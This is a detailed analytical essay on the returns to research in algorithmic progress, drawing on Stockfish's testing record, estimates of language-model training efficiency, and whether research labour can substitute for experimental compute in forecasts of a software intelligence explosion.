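Erdil and colleagues convert Elo to efficiency by treating 99 Elo as equivalent to a doubling of computing speed. By that rule, 61 to 113 Elo amount to a speed-up of only 1.5 to 2.2 times. If the developers' figure of a sixfold speed-up is right, efficiency grew by about 76 per cent a year between 2021 and 2024, and the yield per test has still fallen about tenfold since 2013, rather than fortyfold.

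### Estimating the return from Stockfish's tests

As with computer chips, a steep fall in yield per experiment doesn't determine r. Erdil and colleagues estimated r by fitting the Jones law to 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency, using the number of tests completed each day to measure research effort. Their statistical model allows for sudden jumps like the one in 2020. They repeated the fit on 100 resampled datasets to estimate the standard errors.

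The estimates are 0.39 for λ (standard error 0.08), 0.48 for β (0.07) and 0.83 for r (0.15). Doubling the number of tests would therefore speed up progress by about 31 per cent at first and eventually multiply efficiency by about 1.8. Both effects are less than proportional, although r could well be 1 or slightly more given its standard error.

A simpler method, dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55 per cent a year by the 23 per cent growth in tests, gives an r of 2.4 rather than 0.83. This shortcut works when efficiency and effort have both settled into steady growth, or when λ is large, but neither was true of Stockfish. Fishtest brought a burst of effort to a young engine, so efficiency at first grew much faster than the growth in tests could sustain. With an r of 0.83, tests that grow by 23 per cent a year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent.

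In a rough calculation, the Jones law with the estimated exponents gives gains of 117 Elo in the first year and about 36 a year from 2022 to 2026, compared with measured gains of 120 and about 30. The calculation assumes that tests grow by 23 per cent a year and sets the starting pace so that efficiency grows by an average of 55 per cent a year over the first decade. Steady growth of 55 per cent would have meant about 63 Elo every year. The comparison is not an independent test, because the exponents were estimated from much of the same record, and the later years would no longer match if the sixfold speed-up claimed for Stockfish 17 were correct. But the calculation does show how efficiency can grow more than twice as fast as effort for a decade even when r is below 1.

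The exponents λ and β are easier to separate for Stockfish than in most fields because its testing did not grow in step with its efficiency. If the logarithms of effort and efficiency have a correlation of ρ, n observations are worth only about n(1 − ρ²) uncorrelated ones for telling λ from β. In Bloom et al.'s data on American productivity, ρ is 0.974, much higher than for Stockfish, so 67 years of data are worth only about three such observations.

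Even so, the evidence that tests matter at all is modest. A model in which effort has no effect fits significantly worse than one in which it does (p = 0.004). When the researchers fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the data, the remaining data were about 16 times as likely under the model with effort. They call this a slight advantage and say a different specification could overturn the finding.

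The researchers mainly worry that progress may affect effort as well as result from it. Their estimate of λ will be too high if volunteers run more tests when a promising idea appears, as seems to have happened in 2020, and too low if volunteers try harder when progress stalls. The usual remedy is to find a variable that affects progress only by changing the number of tests. The researchers looked for one but found none that was convincing.

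### Tests, people or money

For the same progress, a faster-growing measure of effort gives a lower r. The number of Stockfish developers grew by about 14 per cent a year between 2018 and 2024, more slowly than the number of tests. Dividing 55 per cent by 14 instead of 23 raises the crude estimate of r from 2.4 to nearly 4, though this is only an illustration because the two growth rates cover different years. The total number of games has probably grown faster than the number of tests, so measuring effort by games would lower r.

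Spending is the hardest measure to apply to volunteers who donate their time and machines. As computing gets cheaper, a given number of games costs less, so spending should grow more slowly than the number of games and give a higher r. In a field that already spends heavily, extra money can also raise wages and other prices, so that twice the spending buys less than twice the research.

None of these measures is right for every purpose. The 0.83 figure applies to tests, and an r calculated from headcount is unsuitable for a laboratory that wants to know what additional experiments will bring.

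### Four other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other fields. They measured effort by the number of different authors publishing in each field. Because they had so little data, they used a Bayesian method, which starts with a range of plausible values and narrows it using the evidence. The starting range for r was very broad, with 90 per cent of the probability between 0.03 and 37.5.

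| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Period | Median r | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

(Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and the efficiency here is the amount of experience it needs. SAT solvers search for values that make a logical formula true. Linear programming finds the best solution to a problem under a set of constraints.)

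All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1, and the evidence for it is particularly weak. The researchers estimated the rate of progress by combining Moore's law's two-year doubling with a statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The intervals assume that the Jones law holds and that the number of authors is the right measure of effort. One data point isn't enough to test either assumption. Counting authors also leaves out experimental compute.

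Epoch AI gives the most weight to chess because the chess data are the best, and it treats the result as weak evidence against progress accelerating once AI systems do the research. It still considers an r above 1 for software "very plausible", based on the results from other fields.

### From these estimates to AI software

Eth and Davidson weigh the same numbers differently in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They define r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and ask whether r would exceed 1, the threshold for accelerating progress, if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of computers. This definition amounts to the Jones law with λ set to 1, so it leaves out any loss from doing more research in parallel.

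They consider computer vision, where r is 1.4, the most relevant of the five fields, and chess less relevant. They mention preliminary internal work at Epoch AI that suggests r is at least as high for language models. As a further check, they compare the median improvement across many families of algorithms, 28 per cent a year, with growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of about 4, which they say to take "with an especially large grain of salt".

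They then adjust the estimate upwards twice. Measures of training efficiency miss gains from fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run, and from methods that make a finished model run faster. Because these gains multiply with gains in training, they might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities that no efficiency measure captures might double it again. Their best guess for r becomes roughly 1 to 4.

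Finally, they lower the range to roughly 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of computers, because all the historical estimates come from periods when computers were getting faster and researchers used the additional power for experiments.

The case for an r above 1 is therefore much stronger for research with growing compute than for the scenario that interests them. The midpoint of the range from 0.5 to 2 is 1 on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that accelerating progress is "at least decently likely" in that scenario, and that nobody can be confident either way.

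The adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to determine the result. The first increase, which doubles r by counting the gains from fine-tuning, also assumes that total research effort grew no faster than the effort already in the estimate. If fine-tuning attracted a rapidly growing share of new researchers, counting both the gains and the researchers would raise r by less.

Forethought largely concedes that the samples are few and the inputs poorly measured. It acknowledges that average researcher quality may have changed, that a different count of researchers might be more apt, and that the true uncertainty is wider than the published intervals. It replies that the results from several fields support the same conclusion, and that the estimates leave out important kinds of progress. But four of the five fields use a count of authors, and an error shared across the fields would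 not average out.

The objection that these fields are unlike frontier AI is harder to assess. Vision is the closest match in method, but its estimate measures the compute needed to train a model, whereas the argument about AI researchers depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson answer that when training takes less compute, developers can use the savings to train larger and more capable models. Chess has far better data and measures something closer to the compute needed to run a model, but a chess engine has one narrow task and its experiments take little compute. Much of the disagreement is about whether to give more weight to chess, for its better data, or to vision, which has poor data but is more similar to frontier AI.

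The choice matters less than the threshold of 1 suggests. In their model, each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer, so if the first took a month, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first year. With the chess estimate of 0.83, each doubling would take about 16 per cent longer, and software would improve more than a hundredfold in the same time. In both cases, progress would slow down from the very fast start that the model assumes.

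The most serious objection is still that fixed computing power could lower r itself. Forethought's main reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers could run more experiments. But Eth and Davidson acknowledge that past researchers may have been picking the easy improvements at each new scale of computing, and that without new scales, returns could diminish more steeply than they do in any of the historical records.

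## The training efficiency of language models since 2012

Language models have no public record like Stockfish's, because AI developers publish little about which changes they tried or how much each one helped. Researchers estimate efficiency gains by comparing finished models that differ in date, size and quality. The estimates range from about 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and the return to research calculated from them varies just as widely.

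### Inferring efficiency from finished models

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss measures how badly it does this, so lower is better. Loss falls in a regular way as developers enlarge the model or train it on more text. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues described the pattern with a formula of this form:

loss = E + a/N^x + b/D^y

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, because text is partly unpredictable. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to data.

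Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues added time to this formula in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token more effective by a fixed percentage every year, so a model from 2020 performs like a larger model from 2015 trained on more data. In the formula, N becomes N·e^(nt) and D becomes D·e^(dt), where t is the number of years elapsed and n and d are the yearly rates of improvement. Training takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so better methods add n + d to the yearly growth rate of "effective compute", on top of any growth in actual compute.

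"Algorithmic progress in language models" draws on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, each with a known size, amount of training data and loss on a standard collection of text. Its best estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore rose about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies a total gain of around 22,000-fold.

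Nobody has observed a gain of that size. Ho and colleagues point out that their dataset contains no gain of even 10,000-fold, and that their estimate doesn't separate data quality from other improvements, since cleaner training text lowers loss just as a better design does. They also had trouble separating better methods from greater scale, because the two arrived together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this overlap might shrink the estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

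Ho and colleagues also tried versions of their formula in which the exponents x and y could vary, so that better methods would save more at some scales than at others. These versions fitted the data about as well as the one they chose. We therefore can't tell from the data whether a typical improvement saves the same share of compute in every model or a larger share in large ones, and the difference matters a great deal.

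### Measuring abilities instead of loss

Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful, including the effects of training that developers add after the main run. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to cover the whole process by using the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Between 2019 and 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months.

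They separated this growth into the part due to more training compute and the part due to better methods. They first estimated how much extra compute lengthens the time horizon when the methods stay the same, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models because each family comes in several sizes trained in nearly the same way. Within a family, 1 per cent more compute was associated with a time horizon about 0.45 per cent longer. At that rate, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year for the time horizon to double every seven months. Actual training compute grew about fourfold a year, so better methods account for the remaining factor of roughly 3.5.

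This is close to Ho and colleagues' figure, but the 95 per cent interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold. The result depends heavily on a slope that comes from only two families. If the slope were 0.6, better methods would account for less than a twofold gain a year. If it were 0.35, they would account for a nearly eightfold gain.

The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, about tenfold a year, also covers the whole process. It comes from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, who also worked on the 2024 estimate. Ho cautions that changing the assumptions can shift such figures by nearly a factor of ten.

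*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum essay, compares three of the middle estimates: the eight-month halving time, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and a threefold rate that researchers derived from prices for open models. The essay argues that the three figures measure different things. If so, their agreement is partly a coincidence and less reassuring than it looks.

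### Taking a modern model apart

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Then, in tests called ablations, they swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

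| Change tested | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87-fold |
| The optimiser AdamW instead of the older SGD | 1.67-fold |
| A newer way of marking the position of each token | 1.44-fold |
| A newer activation function, which shapes each unit's output | 1.17-fold |
| A different schedule for the size of the training steps | under 1.05-fold |

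Gundlach and colleagues also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. The efficiency gains from the individual changes, including the switch from LSTM to Transformer, multiply to 21.7-fold. When they made all the changes together, they measured a gain of only 7.9-fold.

The gap was about as wide for four changes made since the first Transformers, which should have produced a combined gain of 3.55-fold but produced 1.33-fold. (A different reading of the same training runs puts the combined gain at 2.7-fold.) The suggested explanation is that a modern model is built around its modern parts. Similarly, a Model T engine would run worse in a new car than it did in a Model T, so testing it there would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

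The improvements in these tests overlapped, which weakens the case that returns are nearly proportional when a team can keep every improvement. On a logarithmic scale, the four newer changes together delivered between a quarter and four-fifths of the gain expected from testing them separately. A laboratory that adds up the results of its separate experiments will overestimate its progress for the same reason, even if every result is correct.

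Some advances were too hard to test at this size, so Gundlach and colleagues took rough figures from the literature. They credited a factor of 2 to mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token, 3 to better data, and 1.6 to better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9-fold gain from their own experiments gives a total of about 76-fold, or 1.5-fold a year over eleven years. The 22,000-fold estimate is almost 300 times larger.

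The ablations miss some kinds of progress. Several of the changes make training more stable, which can determine whether a large run works at all but barely affects how much compute it takes to train a small model.

### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain appears only in large models. To test this, they trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The reducible part of the loss, the part above E, fell in proportion to C^(−0.089) for an early-style Transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute.

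The Transformer's exponent was 0.089 and the LSTM's was 0.067, so an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33, to match a Transformer trained with compute C. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as C^0.33, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in compute. The modern Transformer's exponent was 0.093, close to 0.089, so the newer components seem to save about the same share of compute at every scale.

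Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the paper's figure for a notable model in 2023, gives a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold since the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, or 72 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Dividing compute better between model size and data accounts for another factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain on the same scale, and everything else contributes a factor of only 2.6. The gains seem to have a heavy tail, like the one economists found in Bing's tests.

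Ho and colleagues also estimated the Transformer's contribution, at 7.2-fold, or about a fifth of all the progress in their data. The two estimates differ so much partly because Ho and colleagues assumed that the Transformer lowers reducible loss by a fixed percentage at every scale.

The larger figure rests on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiment used about 2 × 10^17 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, and a model from 2023 used about 60,000 times as many. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. A cruder way of varying the gap gave a range from 17-fold to two-million-fold. The two big changes made up most of the gain in every case, so that conclusion is much firmer than the estimate of the total.

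Even the yearly rate depends on the choice of dates. Gundlach and colleagues spread their 3,360-fold gain over eleven years and get about 2.1-fold a year. Over the nine years that Ho and colleagues used for their total, the same gain would be 2.5-fold a year, which happens to match the rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite from the paper for frontier models.

The choice of baseline matters even more. The compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute C as C^0.33, efficiency measured against the LSTM rises by nearly 60 per cent a year even if nobody discovers a better algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues work through a similar case, in which developers scale up a mixture-of-experts Transformer. Its efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against the LSTM, but does not grow at all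 when measured against an ordinary modern Transformer.

This is a serious problem for estimating the return to research. An analyst who divides efficiency growth by growth in research effort may credit this year's experiments with later gains from a discovery made in 2017.

### What small experiments can miss

Suppose a researcher tests a new design in a run of 10^17 operations, finds that it is only 80 per cent as efficient as the current one, and drops it. If its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, as the Transformer's did against the LSTM, it would be about 26 times as efficient as the current design at 10^22 operations. A thousand more experiments at 10^17 operations would not have revealed that advantage. This is the problem of predictive validity again, and small tests may be most misleading about the most valuable ideas.

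In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with more compute use most of the increase for a larger model and relatively little for extra data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's team had tested.

According to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the improvements that help most at scale generally also take the most compute to find and confirm. If he is right, a laboratory that doubles its number of experiments by making each one smaller could make less progress than before.

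Small experiments can still be useful for this purpose. Gundlach and colleagues detected the Transformer's better exponent with tiny models, in final experiments that took three days on eight graphics processors that were several generations old. They did this by training each design at many sizes and comparing the slopes. A single run at one size would not have been enough. A laboratory can test its new ideas the same way, but each idea then requires a dozen runs instead of one. The slopes are also much more reliable for showing that a gain grows with scale than for predicting how large it will become.

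In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested training data and model recipes from different years, from GPT-2 in 2019 to the open model OLMo-2. Better data brought most of the improvement, but Patel and Han call it "naive" to conclude that the work on model design mattered much less. Their tests were small, so they would have understated the benefit of any design whose advantage grows with scale.

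### Did researchers find what they were looking for?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large models, and they use two simple formulas to show how much this could matter. Analysts usually assume that capability depends on A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Better algorithms can then raise capability without limit while compute stays fixed. If capability instead depends on min(A, T) × T, where min means the smaller of the two, better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, a developer needs more compute before further discoveries can raise capability.

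They also suggest, in defense of small-scale research, that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. A laboratory that expects ten times more compute next year has little reason to look for methods that work best with this year's compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have good reason to look for such methods and might find many.

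The GPT-2 yardstick gives this some support, because training time fell about 2.5-fold a year even though the target stayed the same modest size. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale figures imply a much slower fall of 1.5-fold a year. The comparison is loose, because the two studies cover different years and model sizes, and because training time also falls when programmers make better use of a chip, which would not change a count of operations. Still, the faster fall is hard to reconcile with the view that small-scale progress must be slow.

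The reply is weaker when applied to what a laboratory should expect from its experiments today. A developer that will train its next model at a very large scale has little use for a method that reduces the compute needed to train small models, unless the savings carry over to that scale.

### A return of about 1

Cunningham and colleagues use these estimates to calculate r, the return to research, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For efficiency, they round Ho and colleagues' result to a threefold rise each year.

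Cunningham and colleagues measure effort as an average of its inputs, weighted by what laboratories spend on each. This assumes that laboratories spend their money sensibly, so that an input that takes a third of the budget also supplies a third of the response to extra inputs. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the weights, but they hardly matter here because Cunningham and colleagues estimate that staff and experimental compute both grow about threefold a year. Effort therefore also grows about threefold, and the return is ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

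The table gives r for the other estimates of efficiency growth, still assuming that effort triples. The last column gives a threshold that Cunningham and colleagues derive from r.

| Estimate of efficiency growth | Growth per year | Implied r | Extra research effort per ECI point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2023 scale | 2.1-fold | 0.68 | 23% |
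| The same, as Cunningham and colleagues cite it | 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues, rounded | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, whole process | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| Ho's 2026 essay, whole process | 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If r is 0.37, doubling research effort eventually raises efficiency by 29 per cent. If r is 2.1, it raises efficiency more than fourfold. The estimate of how fast effort grew is at least as uncertain. The middle estimate of r would be 1.6 if effort had only doubled each year and 0.8 if it had quadrupled.

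The figures also cover different periods. The threefold figure for efficiency comes from models published between 2012 and 2023, mostly by a large research community that shared its results. The staff figure comes from a few leading companies since 2022, and the figure for experimental compute comes from growth in the world's stock of AI chips.

Dividing one growth rate by the other was badly misleading for Stockfish, but it should be less so for language models. In the Jones law, the gap between the current rate of progress and the rate that effort can sustain halves in about ln 2 ÷ (λ × growth rate of R) years. The halving time is almost nine years for Stockfish, whose tests grew by 23 per cent a year, and about fifteen months for AI laboratories whose effort triples each year, if λ is 0.5. The main problem with the calculation here is the quality of the two growth rates.

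### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues want to know r because it helps determine whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in human labour or computing power, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This requires a strong enough feedback loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to research effort.

They measure capability with Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Across past models, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a rise of about 15 points. They assume that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency would raise the score by the same amount.

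A 1 per cent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score. If each point raises research effort by 15 per cent, effort rises by about 1 per cent. With an r of 1, that eventually raises efficiency by another 1 per cent, just enough to sustain the feedback loop. If each point raises effort by more than 15 per cent, progress accelerates.

They estimate that engineers' productivity has actually risen by about 9 per cent per ECI point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, because 1.09^16 is about 4.

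Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure "very likely to be an overestimate". The true response per point should be smaller still, because the figure describes what people do with AI, and labour is only one part of research effort. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise as models improve, and an average over 16 points could hide a much stronger effect from the latest few.

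Their conclusion that the loop is still too weak also depends on r. It reverses if efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year, a rate within Whitfill and colleagues' interval. At tenfold a year, the threshold falls to 7 per cent, and AI would be above it according to the same survey.

Gains that depend on scale may instead push the threshold above 15 per cent, though nobody has measured by how much. The 15-point figure applies when developers add compute, and better algorithms may contribute less when compute is fixed.

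### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues argue more directly that algorithmic progress depends on compute. They treat experimental compute as the only input to research, so in steady growth, efficiency grows r times as fast as experimental compute. If a laboratory's training compute and experimental compute both grow half as fast, its effective compute also grows half as fast. The growth rate of the time horizon halves too, provided that the horizon keeps responding to effective compute as it has so far.

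In OpenAI's spending projections, compute grows more slowly from about 2028. By this estimate, AI systems would then succeed at month-long tasks 50 per cent of the time in 2033, rather than in 2029, as on the old trend. For an 80 per cent success rate, the delay would be seven years.

This argument is separate from Gundlach and colleagues', and both could be right. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, slower compute growth means fewer or smaller experiments, and so fewer discoveries. If gains depend on scale, slower compute growth also makes the discoveries less useful, because developers can't use them in much larger models.

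Whitfill and colleagues make the strong assumption that research labour does not matter, which they acknowledge rules out progress that accelerates through software alone. In an appendix they relax this assumption, using estimates for OpenAI in which labour accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and r is 0.95. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 per cent, instead of 50.

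But that result depends a lot on the slow growth of staff. Under the same formula, if research labour grew nearly sevenfold a year, as it might if coding agents did much of the work, it would fully offset a slowdown in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. The formula allows this because it assumes that extra labour can make up for missing compute, however scarce compute becomes.

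## Whether more research labour can make up for limited compute

A developer that uses coding agents adds research labour but not necessarily chips for experiments. How much the agents speed up algorithmic progress then depends on how far labour can substitute for experimental compute. Estimates for AI research range from perfect complements to strong substitutes, and one paper contains both.

### What developers spend on experiments

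AI developers use most of their research and development compute for work other than the final training runs of models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to final training runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, basic research and other work.

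In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs | Other R&D compute per dollar of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
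| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

Followers should need fewer experiments than OpenAI because they can copy what already works, but only MiniMax's figure fits that expectation, not Z.ai's. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a single video model, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The table measures dollars rather than operations, and chips probably sit idle more often during research, between runs and during debugging.

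Economists hold compute fixed to isolate the effect of additional labour, but in practice AI companies' compute budgets change. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

### A production function for research

The usual tool is the constant-elasticity production function, which combines experimental compute (K) and research labour (L) into research effort (R):

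R = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one can replace the other. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever σ is, so σ matters only when one input grows faster than the other.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights of one half, both start at K = L = 1, and labour grows tenfold while compute stays fixed. At σ = 0.5, the inner exponent is −1, so effort rises to R = 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/10) = 1/0.55, or about 1.8. More labour can only shrink the 0.5/10 term towards zero, so effort can never exceed 1/0.5 = 2. At σ = 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas form, and effort rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. At σ = 2, it rises by a factor of (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)², or about 4.3.

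| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | about 100 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

With ten times the labour, σ = 0.87 and σ = 1 give nearly the same result, although only σ = 0.87 implies a ceiling. A laboratory whose labour has so far increased only modestly could therefore learn little about whether a ceiling exists.

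Tom Davidson examines such ceilings in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI has used a value equivalent to σ = 0.71. Davidson's range for economists' estimates is equivalent to σ between 0.45 and 0.87, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's speed. But those estimates describe the wider economy, and there is no obvious reason why labour should substitute for compute in AI research as it does for machines in a factory.

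The ceiling also depends on where a laboratory starts. If a laboratory had all of OpenAI's chips and a single researcher, hiring a second would nearly double its research effort. Even at σ = 0.5 its ceiling would be far above 2, because so much of its compute was unused. At that σ, the ceiling is 1 divided by compute's current share of the response to extra inputs. If compute supplies a twentieth of the response, the ceiling is 20, and if it supplies four-fifths, the ceiling is 1.25. Giving compute and labour equal weights means assuming that compute's share at today's laboratories is half, which would be a coincidence given that compute has grown much faster than staff.

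### Inferring σ from what developers buy

No laboratory has tested this directly by multiplying its researchers by ten while keeping its number of chips fixed. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, instead try to infer σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, from how much of each developers buy as prices change.

A developer that minimises its costs will spend until the last dollar on researchers adds as much research effort as the last dollar on compute. With the production function above, that condition reduces to

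ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the cost of a researcher and p is the price of a unit of compute. If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to researchers, the developer will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. One can therefore estimate σ by regressing compute per researcher on the relative price.

The data cover OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024. Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018 come from their financial statements. Whitfill and Wu estimated the other wages from job postings, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary makes up 40 per cent of total pay. They priced compute at the rental rates of the chips each developer was probably using each year.

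Whitfill and Wu estimated training compute by adding up Epoch AI's figures for each developer's notable models. No developer publishes its research compute, so they relied on a report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every developer in every year, and they call the result the coarsest of their variables.

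The regression, which has 27 observations and allows for lasting differences between developers, estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) at 2.58. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data, and the larger figure implies a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.3 to 3.9. If the estimate is right, labour and compute are strong substitutes, and additional researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

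Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments near the scale of the newest models, which take more compute as the models grow. They replaced research compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments it could support, which is research compute divided by training compute, times a constant for how well smaller runs can substitute for full-sized ones. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. The larger standard error implies an interval of about −0.9 to 0.7. In theory σ cannot be negative, so the natural reading is that it is close to zero, in which case more labour without more frontier-scale experiments achieves almost nothing.

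### How the same purchases give opposite answers

An invented example shows where the contradiction comes from. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and a developer responds by using 380 times as much of it per researcher. The response is far more than tenfold, so σ is well above 1. (It is 2.58, because 10^2.58 is about 380.)

Now suppose the developer's training runs grew 1,000-fold over the same years. A frontier-scale experiment then needs 1,000 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs 100 times as much relative to a researcher. The developer's research compute now pays for only 0.38 times as many of these experiments per researcher as before. The quantity has fallen by only about 60 per cent after a hundredfold rise in price, which implies a σ of about 0.2. The fall is so small relative to the price rise that the developer apparently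 can't do without these experiments.

The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers need computing operations or trials at the scale of the current frontier. Operations have become much cheaper and developers have bought enormous quantities of them, while frontier-scale trials have become much more expensive and developers have barely cut back on them.

Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is correct. They note one point against the version that counts total compute, which is that controlling for training compute should not have changed σ if that version were right. This test is weak with their data because they calculate research compute as training compute divided by three, so they are controlling for the same series that they are trying to explain. Once training compute is in the regression, only headcount is left to vary.

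The one-to-three ratio is another problem. Epoch AI combined OpenAI's "research" and "training" spending because it could not establish how OpenAI distinguishes them. OpenAI's reported $3 billion of training compute was about six times the cost of its final runs, so much of it must have gone to experiments that were counted as training. By Epoch's figures, other R&D compute outweighed final training by about nine to one. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the estimates of σ would not be affected, because the constant in the regression would absorb the error. If the ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the frontier-scale one could be "badly wrong". Their constant ratio implies that each developer had enough compute to run the same number of frontier-scale experiments in 2024 as in its first year.

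That assumption also makes a σ of exactly zero hard to believe. At zero, researchers and frontier-scale experiments are perfect complements, so a cost-minimising developer keeps them in fixed proportion. If the number of experiments never changed, headcount should not have changed either. Yet OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, according to figures cited in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026). A σ of 0.2 or 0.4 would fit this hiring better, and both values are within the margin of error, but either would still imply a severe bottleneck.

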